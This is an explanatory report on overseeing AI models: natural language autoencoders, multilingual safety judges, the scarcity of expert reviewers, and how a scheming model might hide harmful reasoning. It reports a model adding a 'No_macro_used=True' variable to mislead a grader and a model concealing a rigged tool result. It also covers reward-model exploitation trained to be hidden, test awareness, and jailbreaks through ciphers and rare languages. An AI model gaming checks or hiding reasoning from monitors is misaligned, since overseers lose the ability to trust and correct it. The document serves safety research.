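Karne's method would work for encoded text with little change. Researchers could convert the English sentences into ROT13, Base64 or look-alike letters and count how often features that were active on the original become inactive. They would first have to exclude any encoded sentence that the model couldn't restate in plain English. Karne doesn't report such a check for Serbian, so some of the misses in Cyrillic may come from sentences that Gemma didn't fully understand.

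## Natural language autoencoders as a substitute for expert readers

A feature label describes in a few words a pattern that may occur in thousands of texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a newer method that produces several English sentences about a single activation. If these descriptions were reliable, a reviewer could find out what a model was doing with a request in Amharic or in cipher without being able to read it. The descriptions have helped Anthropic audit Claude, but they also contain many false details, which a reviewer who can't read the request has little chance of noticing.

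### From an activation to English and back

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers scale activations to length 1, so only their directions matter. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and R(z) is (0.8, 0.6), each number is off by 0.2 and the loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

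They report the result as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave a loss of 0.4, a loss of 0.08 would mean the descriptions explained 80% of the variance. The finished versions for three Claude models explained between 60% and 80%.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Two parts of the training keep it in ordinary English. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read hundreds of thousands of text extracts and wrote what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both copies learned from these summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for smaller rebuilding errors and penalized it for drifting too far from its earlier style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even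 as the rebuilding improved.

The two copies could still have developed a private code that looked like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Descriptions of foreign-language text

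The verbalizer could replace specialists because it starts as a copy of the model under study, so it should be able to handle whatever languages and technical subjects that model can handle. It writes in English because it was trained on English summaries. It also doesn't need a person to suggest what to look for, which was the main obstacle with the Base64 feature.

The most detailed example involving other languages comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a user in distress mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

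The researchers then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each conversation, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to, long before it switched, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model was guessing the user's "real" native language from weak clues. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

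This discovery was useful and didn't require a Russian specialist. It shows that the method can reveal which language a model is about to use, but the prompts were in English, so it doesn't show that the method can accurately describe a text in that language.

Two short excerpts come closer to that. They describe activations from MMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages. One mentions "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" and the other a Nigerian exam answer in progress. An English-speaking reviewer would learn roughly where the text came from and what kind it was. But Hausa and Yoruba belong to different language families, so the reviewer would not know whether to hire a Hausa or a Yoruba translator. Neither excerpt gives the subject of the question.

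Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no tests on Base64 or ciphers and no measure of accuracy by language. Accuracy by language would be easy to test with professional translations. Researchers could have the autoencoder describe activations from the Amharic version of a text, then check each claim in the description against the English version, without needing anyone who reads Amharic. For ciphers, they could encode the English text themselves.

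### Results in audits

In other cases the descriptions revealed something the model had not written. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was working on a task that prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. In a test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

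The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised safety tests as tests. For each conversation they described 50 randomly chosen tokens and flagged the conversation if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that 16% of conversations were flagged in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests the researchers edited.

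Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these comparisons don't show the model believed it was being tested. An activation that represented artificial wording or an exam format would change in much the same way.

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. This training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to find the motive behind them, which the researchers already knew. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% with other tools.

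That is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from a later layer included particular habits but not the motive. When the auditor could search the pretraining documents where the model had learned about the flaws, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

### False claims

The descriptions often include details that are not in the text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' introductory example, a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilding improved.

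General claims are more reliable than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), by Zhang and Turner, reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 version's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. A description of an article on Korean history is fairly likely to mention Korean history, but it may also name a king who isn't in the article.

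Zhang and Turner tested whether training would correct false claims if it started with more of them. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude was told to make false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. Another Claude model then checked the claims against the text and rated 7.6% as true for the normal version and 0.7% for the other. The main training had lowered the normal version's figure from 21%.

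Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and Zhang and Turner used only a fifth of the usual number of documents, so these percentages probably don't apply to Claude. Still, the experiment shows that descriptions can be almost entirely false and yet allow nearly as good a reconstruction. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. A version trained with only the passage about the last token explained 67% of the variance.

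### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates two things that a description might do: identify which activation it came from, and distinguish a true account of that activation from a false one. The study used a published version of the method for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. It scored any description c of an activation h by how closely the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it:

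score = cos(R(c), h)

For each conversation, Denamganaï compared the original description with those of eight other conversations. The original scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Another language model then rewrote each original to make one, two or four claims false while keeping nearly all the wording, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a single false claim, it scored higher 60.2% of the time, based on 35 conversations (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

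The loss explains much of this pattern. It compares each reconstruction with one target activation and does not test whether a false description would have done as well. Descriptions of different conversations differ in many words, so the reconstructor produces very different activations from them. But two descriptions that differ in one word produce almost the same activation, even when only one is true.

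The angles in the experiment show how small the effect is. The reconstructor's attempts were already about 22 degrees away from the original activation. Changing one word moved an attempt by 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The error grows by only 0.06 degrees, which matches the average that Denamganaï measured for false claims.

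| Change to the description | Average increase in rebuilding error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim unchanged | 1.78° |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86° |

A true description in new words therefore did more damage to the rebuilding than a false one in nearly the same words.

An important weakness of the study is that it treats every original description as true. Many probably contained false claims already, and when one false claim replaces another, the original should do better only by chance. Suppose that only 20% of the altered claims were true before the change, and that the original always did better in those cases and half the time in the other 80%. The original would then do better 20% + 40% = 60% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. That would hardly reassure a reader, because most of the original claims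 would be false.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar argument about claims that can't be checked against the text. Suppose a description has two parts: the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the rebuilt activation.

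### From reading to checking

Anthropic says factual errors are easy to catch by checking the original text. That is true for an English-speaking reviewer with an English text about an everyday subject, but not for a reviewer who needs the description because the text is in Amharic. If the description mentions storing pesticides when the user asked about making them, that reviewer will find both versions equally plausible. A plain-English text on virology causes a similar problem, since a reviewer might confirm that it is about viruses without being able to tell whether the description of the method is right.

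Even deciding what counts as an error can take specialist knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a description that mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. This is the Korean title of the *Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*, so if a text used the English title, a checker who knew no Korean could easily mark a correct claim as false.

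Experts would therefore still be needed, but to check the descriptions rather than to read every conversation. This could still save a lot of work. If the descriptions flagged 200 of 10,000 conversations, a specialist could read only those 200. But that specialist would miss any harmful conversation that the method described as harmless. Someone would also have to read a sample of the rest, and the sample would have to be large if harmful conversations are rare.

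Base64 is an easier case, because a reviewer can decode the text with ordinary software and compare it with the description. For a foreign language, a second language model could translate the text, although translation is least reliable for languages whose specialists are hardest to find. With a good translation, the reviewer may not need the description to find out what the text says. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to measure how informative the descriptions are. The method is more valuable for things the text doesn't show, such as the grader in the macro case, but a translation can't confirm those claims.

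Two other checks don't require reading the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, and removing a true claim from a description tends to increase the rebuilding error more than removing a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the second check a weak test of any single claim. A reviewer could use both checks to decide which claims to send to a specialist first, but not to clear a conversation.

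### Checks by intervention

Researchers can also test a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In the couplet, the prompt supplied a first line ending in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 wrote a second line that rhymed it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and computed

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

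They scaled this difference and added it to the model's activation at the end of the first line. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or "house" instead.

In a second test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't name the answer. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

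Šekrst and Geld accept that these tests show a connection between the activation and the model's behaviour, but not that they show the description of the activation is correct. In the second test, the activation might represent a belief about rewards or just the instructions in the prompt. They propose testing each claim in a description in the same way. If editing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, researchers should mark the claim as unverified. If the rebuilt activation does change, they can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

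A reviewer could run such a test without reading the input, provided the result was easy to recognise. Suppose the description of a request in an unfamiliar language mentions poison and the model refuses. The reviewer could change "poison" to "bread" in the description and see whether the model stops refusing. A clear result would show only how the model had interpreted the request. If the model had mistranslated a word for "medicine" as "poison", the reviewer could get the same result and not discover the error.

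### Improvements in November 2026

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made three main changes to the method, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, and a weighted summary of activations from earlier in the text. In a short final stage of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compares each description with the text and several likely continuations, and gives a higher reward for specific, correct claims. Together, the changes improved most of their test results, and the final stage substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were true.

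Rewarding accuracy throughout training reduced false claims, mainly by making the descriptions vaguer. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the description trained without this reward named the wrong universities, while the one trained with it referred to an academic event involving Korean language or culture. The second is safer to rely on but less useful to a reviewer who needs details. Rewarding accuracy only in the last 50 training steps mostly avoided this vagueness.

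The new reward depends on what the judge can check. The judge is told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, which it can't verify. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the claims that matter most in an audit for hidden motives. The same is true of claims about the input if the judge can't read it, although a developer could use a judge that knows more languages than the model under study.

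Neither the new design nor longer training made much difference on a test in which Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and the descriptions had to show whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. On two other tests, identifying the historical period of a book and the technique behind a mathematical answer, results improved early in training and then got worse, even though the rebuilding kept improving.

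One result suggests that the descriptions can reveal knowledge a model doesn't readily report. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked it to name each writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone, so a stronger model can sometimes replace both the descriptions and the specialist.

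None of these changes makes the method compare a true description with a similar false one. Denamganaï suggests adding that comparison to the training. A standard way to do so is with the loss

max(0, m − score(true) + score(false))

where m is the smallest acceptable gap between the scores. If m is 0.1 and the two descriptions score 0.93 and 0.92, the loss is 0.09, and training pushes the scores further apart. This might work well for pairs such as "trademark" and "copyright", which a language model can write and check against an English conversation. For an Amharic text or a laboratory method, someone would first have to know which of two similar descriptions was true.

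## The supply of specialist reviewers for rare languages and hazardous science

A natural language autoencoder may describe an Amharic text or a laboratory method in English, but someone who knows the language or the subject still has to check the description. Such people are scarce for different reasons. Telugu, a language of southern India, has tens of millions of speakers, so a developer mainly has to hire one as a reviewer. Few scientists are both qualified to judge an answer about pathogens and trusted to see it. A chess program can contain knowledge that no player has learned yet, so there may be no qualified reviewer.

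### An official test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main official test of whether a language model can stand in for native speakers. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore, ran the test in early 2025. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

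The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators from the institutes answered the same two questions. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each, and Korean had four.

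| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

Disagreement was highest in Japanese and lowest in Swahili, so the judges were not simply worst in the languages with the least text. But the percentages are hard to compare. Attempts to override instructions caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, and the Cantonese set had none. The judge was also often reading a different language from the one listed in the table. One of the models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and neither model often replied fully in Cantonese.

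The judge's most common mistake, which had little to do with language, was accepting harmful replies because they opened with a warning. One model, asked in Telugu how to run an advertising campaign with a faked video of a brand's spokesperson, replied in English with a step-by-step procedure and a short section on ethics. The judge accepted this reply too, and a judge with better Telugu would probably have done the same.

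Other mistakes did depend on language or local knowledge. Farsi speakers may find a blunt refusal rude, and the models' Farsi refusals often began with an explanation. The judge tended to miss a refusal unless it came at the start of the response. It also missed the problem when a model, answering in Farsi, declined to reveal defence secrets but suggested a messaging app popular with Farsi speakers for passing on such information.

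Native speakers also bring assumptions from where they live. Canada's institute handled Cantonese, and its annotator judged the replies by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test for copyright violation using T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

### What the agreement figures hide

Japan's institute published more detailed counts for 800 replies, 400 from each model. The counts show how many replies the judge rejected out of those that people found unacceptable.

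| Model tested | Unacceptable to annotators | Judge also rejected | Judge accepted | Agreement on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 | 90.0% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 | 95.3% |

The judge never rejected a reply that the annotators accepted, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable replies and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. The judge and the annotators agreed more often on Model 2 only because more of its replies were harmless, and those are easy to agree on. Without human annotators, the institute would have found 6.5% of the replies unacceptable instead of 13.9%.

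Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for easy agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the annotators and the judge each rejected replies at their usual rates but chose them at random. For Model 1, the annotators rejected 20.25% of replies and the judge rejected 10.25%. By chance, both would accept 71.6% of replies and both would reject 2.1%, so p_e is about 0.737. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737), or 0.62. For Model 2, kappa is 0.52.

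The Japanese results show that a judge can have a kappa above 0.6 and still miss half of the harmful replies. This matters for studies that report only kappa, such as *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages. Its 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 replies that GPT-4o had judged, and the average kappa was 0.64, which the study describes as good agreement. *IndicSafe* used four categories instead of two, so the number of missed harmful replies could be quite different from the Japanese figure.

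Agreement was better in *IndicSafeEval* (2026), where two native speakers checked each example. For the simple choice between safe and unsafe, kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. These scores are good evidence that a model can judge ordinary replies well in at least some languages other than English.

The human verdicts are not entirely reliable either. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, annotators could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they reread a reply. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator, so we can't tell how many of the disagreements with the judge were the annotator's mistakes.

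### Are judges weakest where reviewers are scarcest?

The institutes ran a harder test in mid-2025, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. This time the models acted as agents that could use simulated tools to send messages or move money. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, while others were harmless but could lead the agent to leak private information. Annotators and two judge models assessed everything each agent had done. The annotators' main worksheet no longer showed the judges' verdicts.

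One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. This supports the objection that automatic judges fail in the languages where developers are least likely to have someone who can check them.

However, language was not the only cause of the disagreement. On fraud tasks in Swahili, the same judge disagreed with the annotators on 22.1% of one agent's attempts and 53.2% of the other's, so the difference must come from what the agents did. The second agent often asked for more information when it should have refused, which left it unclear whether it was cooperating. Hindi had some of the highest disagreement here but a kappa of 0.84 in *IndicSafeEval*, where the judge assessed only written replies. The judges were different too, but an agent's actions are probably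 harder to judge than a single answer in any language.

Hindi has about 600 million speakers, so a shortage of people who could do the work does not explain why a developer has no Hindi reviewer. All the languages in the two exercises have tens of millions of speakers, so neither exercise tests the objection for a much smaller language such as Romansh. Judges may well be worse in such languages, but measuring how much worse would require the reviewers who are hard to find.

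### Biologists with access to the model

Hazardous science has a different bottleneck, since reviewers need skill in prompting the model as well as subject knowledge. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with leading biosecurity experts over six months, or about six hours a week. The experts tried to get harmful biological information out of the company's model and assessed what it produced. They first had to learn how to prompt the model and get round its refusals.

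They worked through a separate secure interface, without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public products. Anthropic wrote that such work needs trusted partners and strong information security. A reviewer therefore needs scientific knowledge, some skill with language models and permission to see the results, and each requirement reduces the number of people who qualify.

If each of the 3,000 replies in *IndicSafe* took three minutes to check, the annotators spent about 150 hours in total, or a little over eight hours each. A developer can finish a task of that size quickly by hiring more bilingual people. Adding biosecurity experts is much harder, because each new person who sees dangerous material adds risk.

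The same secrecy makes it hard for institutes to share work. Singapore put the prompts from the multilingual exercise in a public repository, where anyone can check or reuse them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, Canada's institute recommends publishing the aim and method but withholding sensitive data, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is sensible, but outside scientists can't check the original judgements unless they are first given access.

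A small number of experts can cover more work by writing down what reviewers should look for. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

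This trial measured how much the model helped people, not whether a reviewer can recognise a dangerous answer. A rubric could help with both. Specialists write it once, and less specialised graders can then apply it many times. But it covers only what the specialists expected, so a dangerous plan that took an unusual route might get a low score.

Expert reviewers can also rely on wrong assumptions. Many assessments of biological risk assume that the work requires tacit knowledge, meaning practical skills that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this assumption can create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One case in chemistry doesn't show that biology is equally easy to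 learn from instructions. But a specialist who wrongly believes that a beginner could never use an answer will mark a dangerous answer as safe, and adding reviewers who share that belief won't help.

The model may also surpass its reviewers' expertise. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude went within a year from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. That comparison relied on an answer key. Without one, a specialist reviewing a new and surprising answer may not be able to tell whether the model is wrong or the specialist has missed something.

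### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied a case where nobody had the knowledge in advance. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. The researchers wanted to know whether its activations contained ideas new to human players, and whether the best players could learn them.

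They represented each idea as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations, and looked for the v that satisfied

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. For the direction (3, 0, 0) this sum is 3, and for (2, 2, −1) it is 5. If both met the constraints, the method would choose the first. This favours directions that use only a few numbers and leave out irrelevant information.

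The researchers then filtered the results by computer before showing any to a person. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. It also had to be teachable, which they tested by whether it helped another AI system that didn't already know it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve chess puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves, and they matched its choices more often afterwards. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row, the first step in regrouping its pieces on the other side.

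This suggests that people can learn at least some of what a stronger system knows, but the evidence is limited. The study compared four players with their own earlier results, so it is hard to tell whether they learned a concept or got used to a type of puzzle. The method also depended on players who could work out an idea from examples without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players partly for this ability, and higher pay would not quickly produce many more of them.

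Chess is also an unusually easy subject for such a study. Researchers can check whether a move is good much more easily than whether a new claim in medicine or biology is true. Chess puzzles involve no secrets, so anyone can look at them. If a new idea from a model concerned pathogens, a few specialists would be best able to learn it, and testing whether they had understood it might require dangerous experiments.

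The computer filtering is probably the most useful part for other fields. It let the grandmasters spend their time only on ideas that had already passed two tests. But a safety team would have to choose its filters carefully, because this method would never show a human expert a concept that another AI system can't learn easily, even if that concept mattered for safety.

### Which remedies fit which shortage

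Translation helps only when language is the obstacle. Translating a Telugu answer about virology into English lets more people read it, but judging whether it is dangerous still takes knowledge of virology. Even when language is the obstacle, translation can change what a test measures. In the Malay part of the multilingual exercise, a request to "forge" handwriting used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Canada's institute translated some Telugu prompts from English versions of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second. One Telugu reply was so garbled that the translator could only guess at its meaning.

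Model judges are cheap enough to grade every response. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives the usual reason for using them, that multilingual annotators are scarce and expensive. But a safety test can use different annotators for each language, as *IndicSafe* did with people who knew English and one other language.

A small amount of paid human work can also correct a judge's results. In the Japanese data, the judge accepted 748 replies, of which people found 59 unacceptable. If a Japanese speaker read a random 100 of the accepted replies, they would find about eight unacceptable, which scales up to an estimate of 60 missed replies in total. With a sample this small, the true number could be from about 20 to 100, but even 20 would mean that the judge's count of unacceptable replies was too low. At three minutes each, reading the sample would take five hours.

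Checking only the replies that the judge rejects would be a mistake. In this case the annotators would have confirmed all 52 rejections, concluded that the judge was excellent, and never seen the other 59. Vij and colleagues suggest saving time by having software flag borderline replies for people to read. But if a warning at the start of a reply causes the judge to misclassify it, the judge may not mark it as borderline, so people would still need to read a random sample of the rest.

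Vij and colleagues chose the judge model partly on price, and they recommend more varied annotators and more cross-checking, both of which would cost more. They don't estimate what the human work cost or conclude that it was too expensive. The network's later guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends balancing thoroughness against budget. It also recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is good advice for languages, but the guidance leaves out assessments that require specialist expertise, where the main difficulty is finding someone to judge the sample.

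Sharing reviewers between countries works well for languages. Canada's institute covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, while Kenya's covered Swahili, so each institute could draw on speakers it already had. Four or five reviewers per language would be better than one, because this would show how often they disagree. For hazardous science, countries would first have to agree on who may see sensitive information. A shared pool of cleared scientists could still be worthwhile, since most institutes probably can't employ a specialist in every dangerous field.

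If a developer can't find enough qualified reviewers, it can add safeguards without waiting to confirm that a model is dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for treating its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology before it had definitive evidence of the risk. This approach reduces the harm from a missed danger but imposes some unnecessary restrictions. It makes more sense for biological weapons than for everyday requests in Telugu, where reviewers are easier to hire.

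The shortage of language reviewers is mostly a matter of priorities, which show some signs of changing. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) reports that voluntary commitments launched in New Delhi in 2026 call for AI developers to test their models in many languages. However, many languages with millions of speakers still appear in only one benchmark.

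More money is going into training data for underrepresented languages. The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* describes a group of 60 partners, including Anthropic and Google, that aims to reach more than 3 billion people over five years. Better data should make models more useful in these languages, and developers could also hire the speakers who help collect it to review the models' output. If developers pay only for the data, models will become more capable in languages that still have no reviewers.

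## Whether a model could hide harmful computation where nobody can check

If a developer has no Amharic reviewer, that might benefit both an attacker who wants a harmful answer from a model and a scheming model, meaning one that pursues hidden aims while appearing to comply. Attacks through encoded text and rare languages are well documented. For scheming models, most of the evidence concerns the separate abilities they would need, and some of that evidence changed sharply in September 2026.

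### An attacker and a scheming model

An attacker chooses the input, so they can put the same request to a model in Zulu, then in Base64, then in a cipher, and keep whichever version works. This requires only that the model can handle the text and that its safeguards are weak there. The attacker can find these gaps by trial and error, without knowing in advance where they are.

A scheming model has much less freedom. Users choose the tasks and usually the language. The model controls what it writes, and perhaps to some extent how it represents things internally. Suppose it wanted to work out how to sabotage a program without anyone noticing. To do this in a domain that nobody checks, it would need four things:

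1. **Ability.** It can do the task in the obscure domain.
2. **Weak safeguards.** Monitors and reviewers are likely to miss the harm there.
3. **Steering.** It can move its own computation there when the task doesn't require it.
4. **Knowledge or training.** It knows which domains are unwatched, or its training has pushed it towards them.

All four conditions have to hold for the same domain. A model that reasons well in French would hide little by doing so, because many reviewers read French.

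The distinction is less clear for agents that work in groups. An agent that writes instructions for other agents chooses their inputs, so it has some of an attacker's freedom. But a monitor can inspect its messages.

### Reasoning ability across languages

A chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes out. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how well eight open models reason in different languages, using multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They first asked each model to think in the language of the question, then forced it to by inserting a sentence in that language at the start of its reasoning.

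| Model | English, asked | Swahili, asked | Swahili, forced | Yoruba, asked | Yoruba, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-70B | 84% | 63% | 62% | 40% | 36% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 78% | 38% | 35% | 28% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 48% | 24% | 42% | 20% |

When only asked to reason in a particular language, the models did most of their thinking in other languages, usually English. Forcing Qwen3-14B to reason in Swahili or Yoruba cut its accuracy by half, to roughly the 25% that guessing would give. The largest model lost almost nothing in Swahili, so its lower score there probably comes more from difficulty with the questions than from reasoning in the language.

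A model can also do some of its reasoning without writing it down. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, from January 2026, measured this in 11 languages. The researchers cut off a model's written reasoning at regular points and asked for the answer immediately. If the model was right before the answer had appeared in the text, it had presumably worked out part of the solution internally. The score is

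hidden reasoning = average over all cut-off points of a × (1 − g)

where a is the share of problems the model gets right at that point, and g is the share of those for which the answer is already in the visible text. If a model gets 60% right halfway through, and a third of those answers are already written down, that point contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

These are the scores for the largest model tested, which has 32 billion parameters:

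| Problems | English | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hidden reasoning was weaker in Swahili and Telugu, and almost absent on hard problems in every language. In some cases, the model may have been recalling memorized answers instead of reasoning. When the researchers changed one number in each of the school problems it could solve with no written reasoning, it still gave the old answer for 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones.

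The probability of the correct answer also rose across layers in much the same way in every language. This fits the evidence that models turn different languages into shared concepts, and it would help a reviewer whose tools work in English. However, activations for Swahili and Telugu were less similar to those for English than German or French activations were, so such tools might still miss more in Swahili and Telugu.

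The results on hard problems no longer describe the best models. In tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI had Astra solve competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. It solved about half of the problems that take a person 31 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that success rate only on problems that take 3.6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar figure on a wider range of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Neither figure shows how much of this ability carries over to Swahili, but even a large loss would leave Astra well ahead of the models in the January study.

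Models are less limited by ability in specialist subjects than in encoded text. Fang and Marks found that open models couldn't reason legibly in ROT13 without extra training, but a model can reason about virology in plain English, and some models already outperform virologists on troubleshooting tests.

### Which safeguards matter

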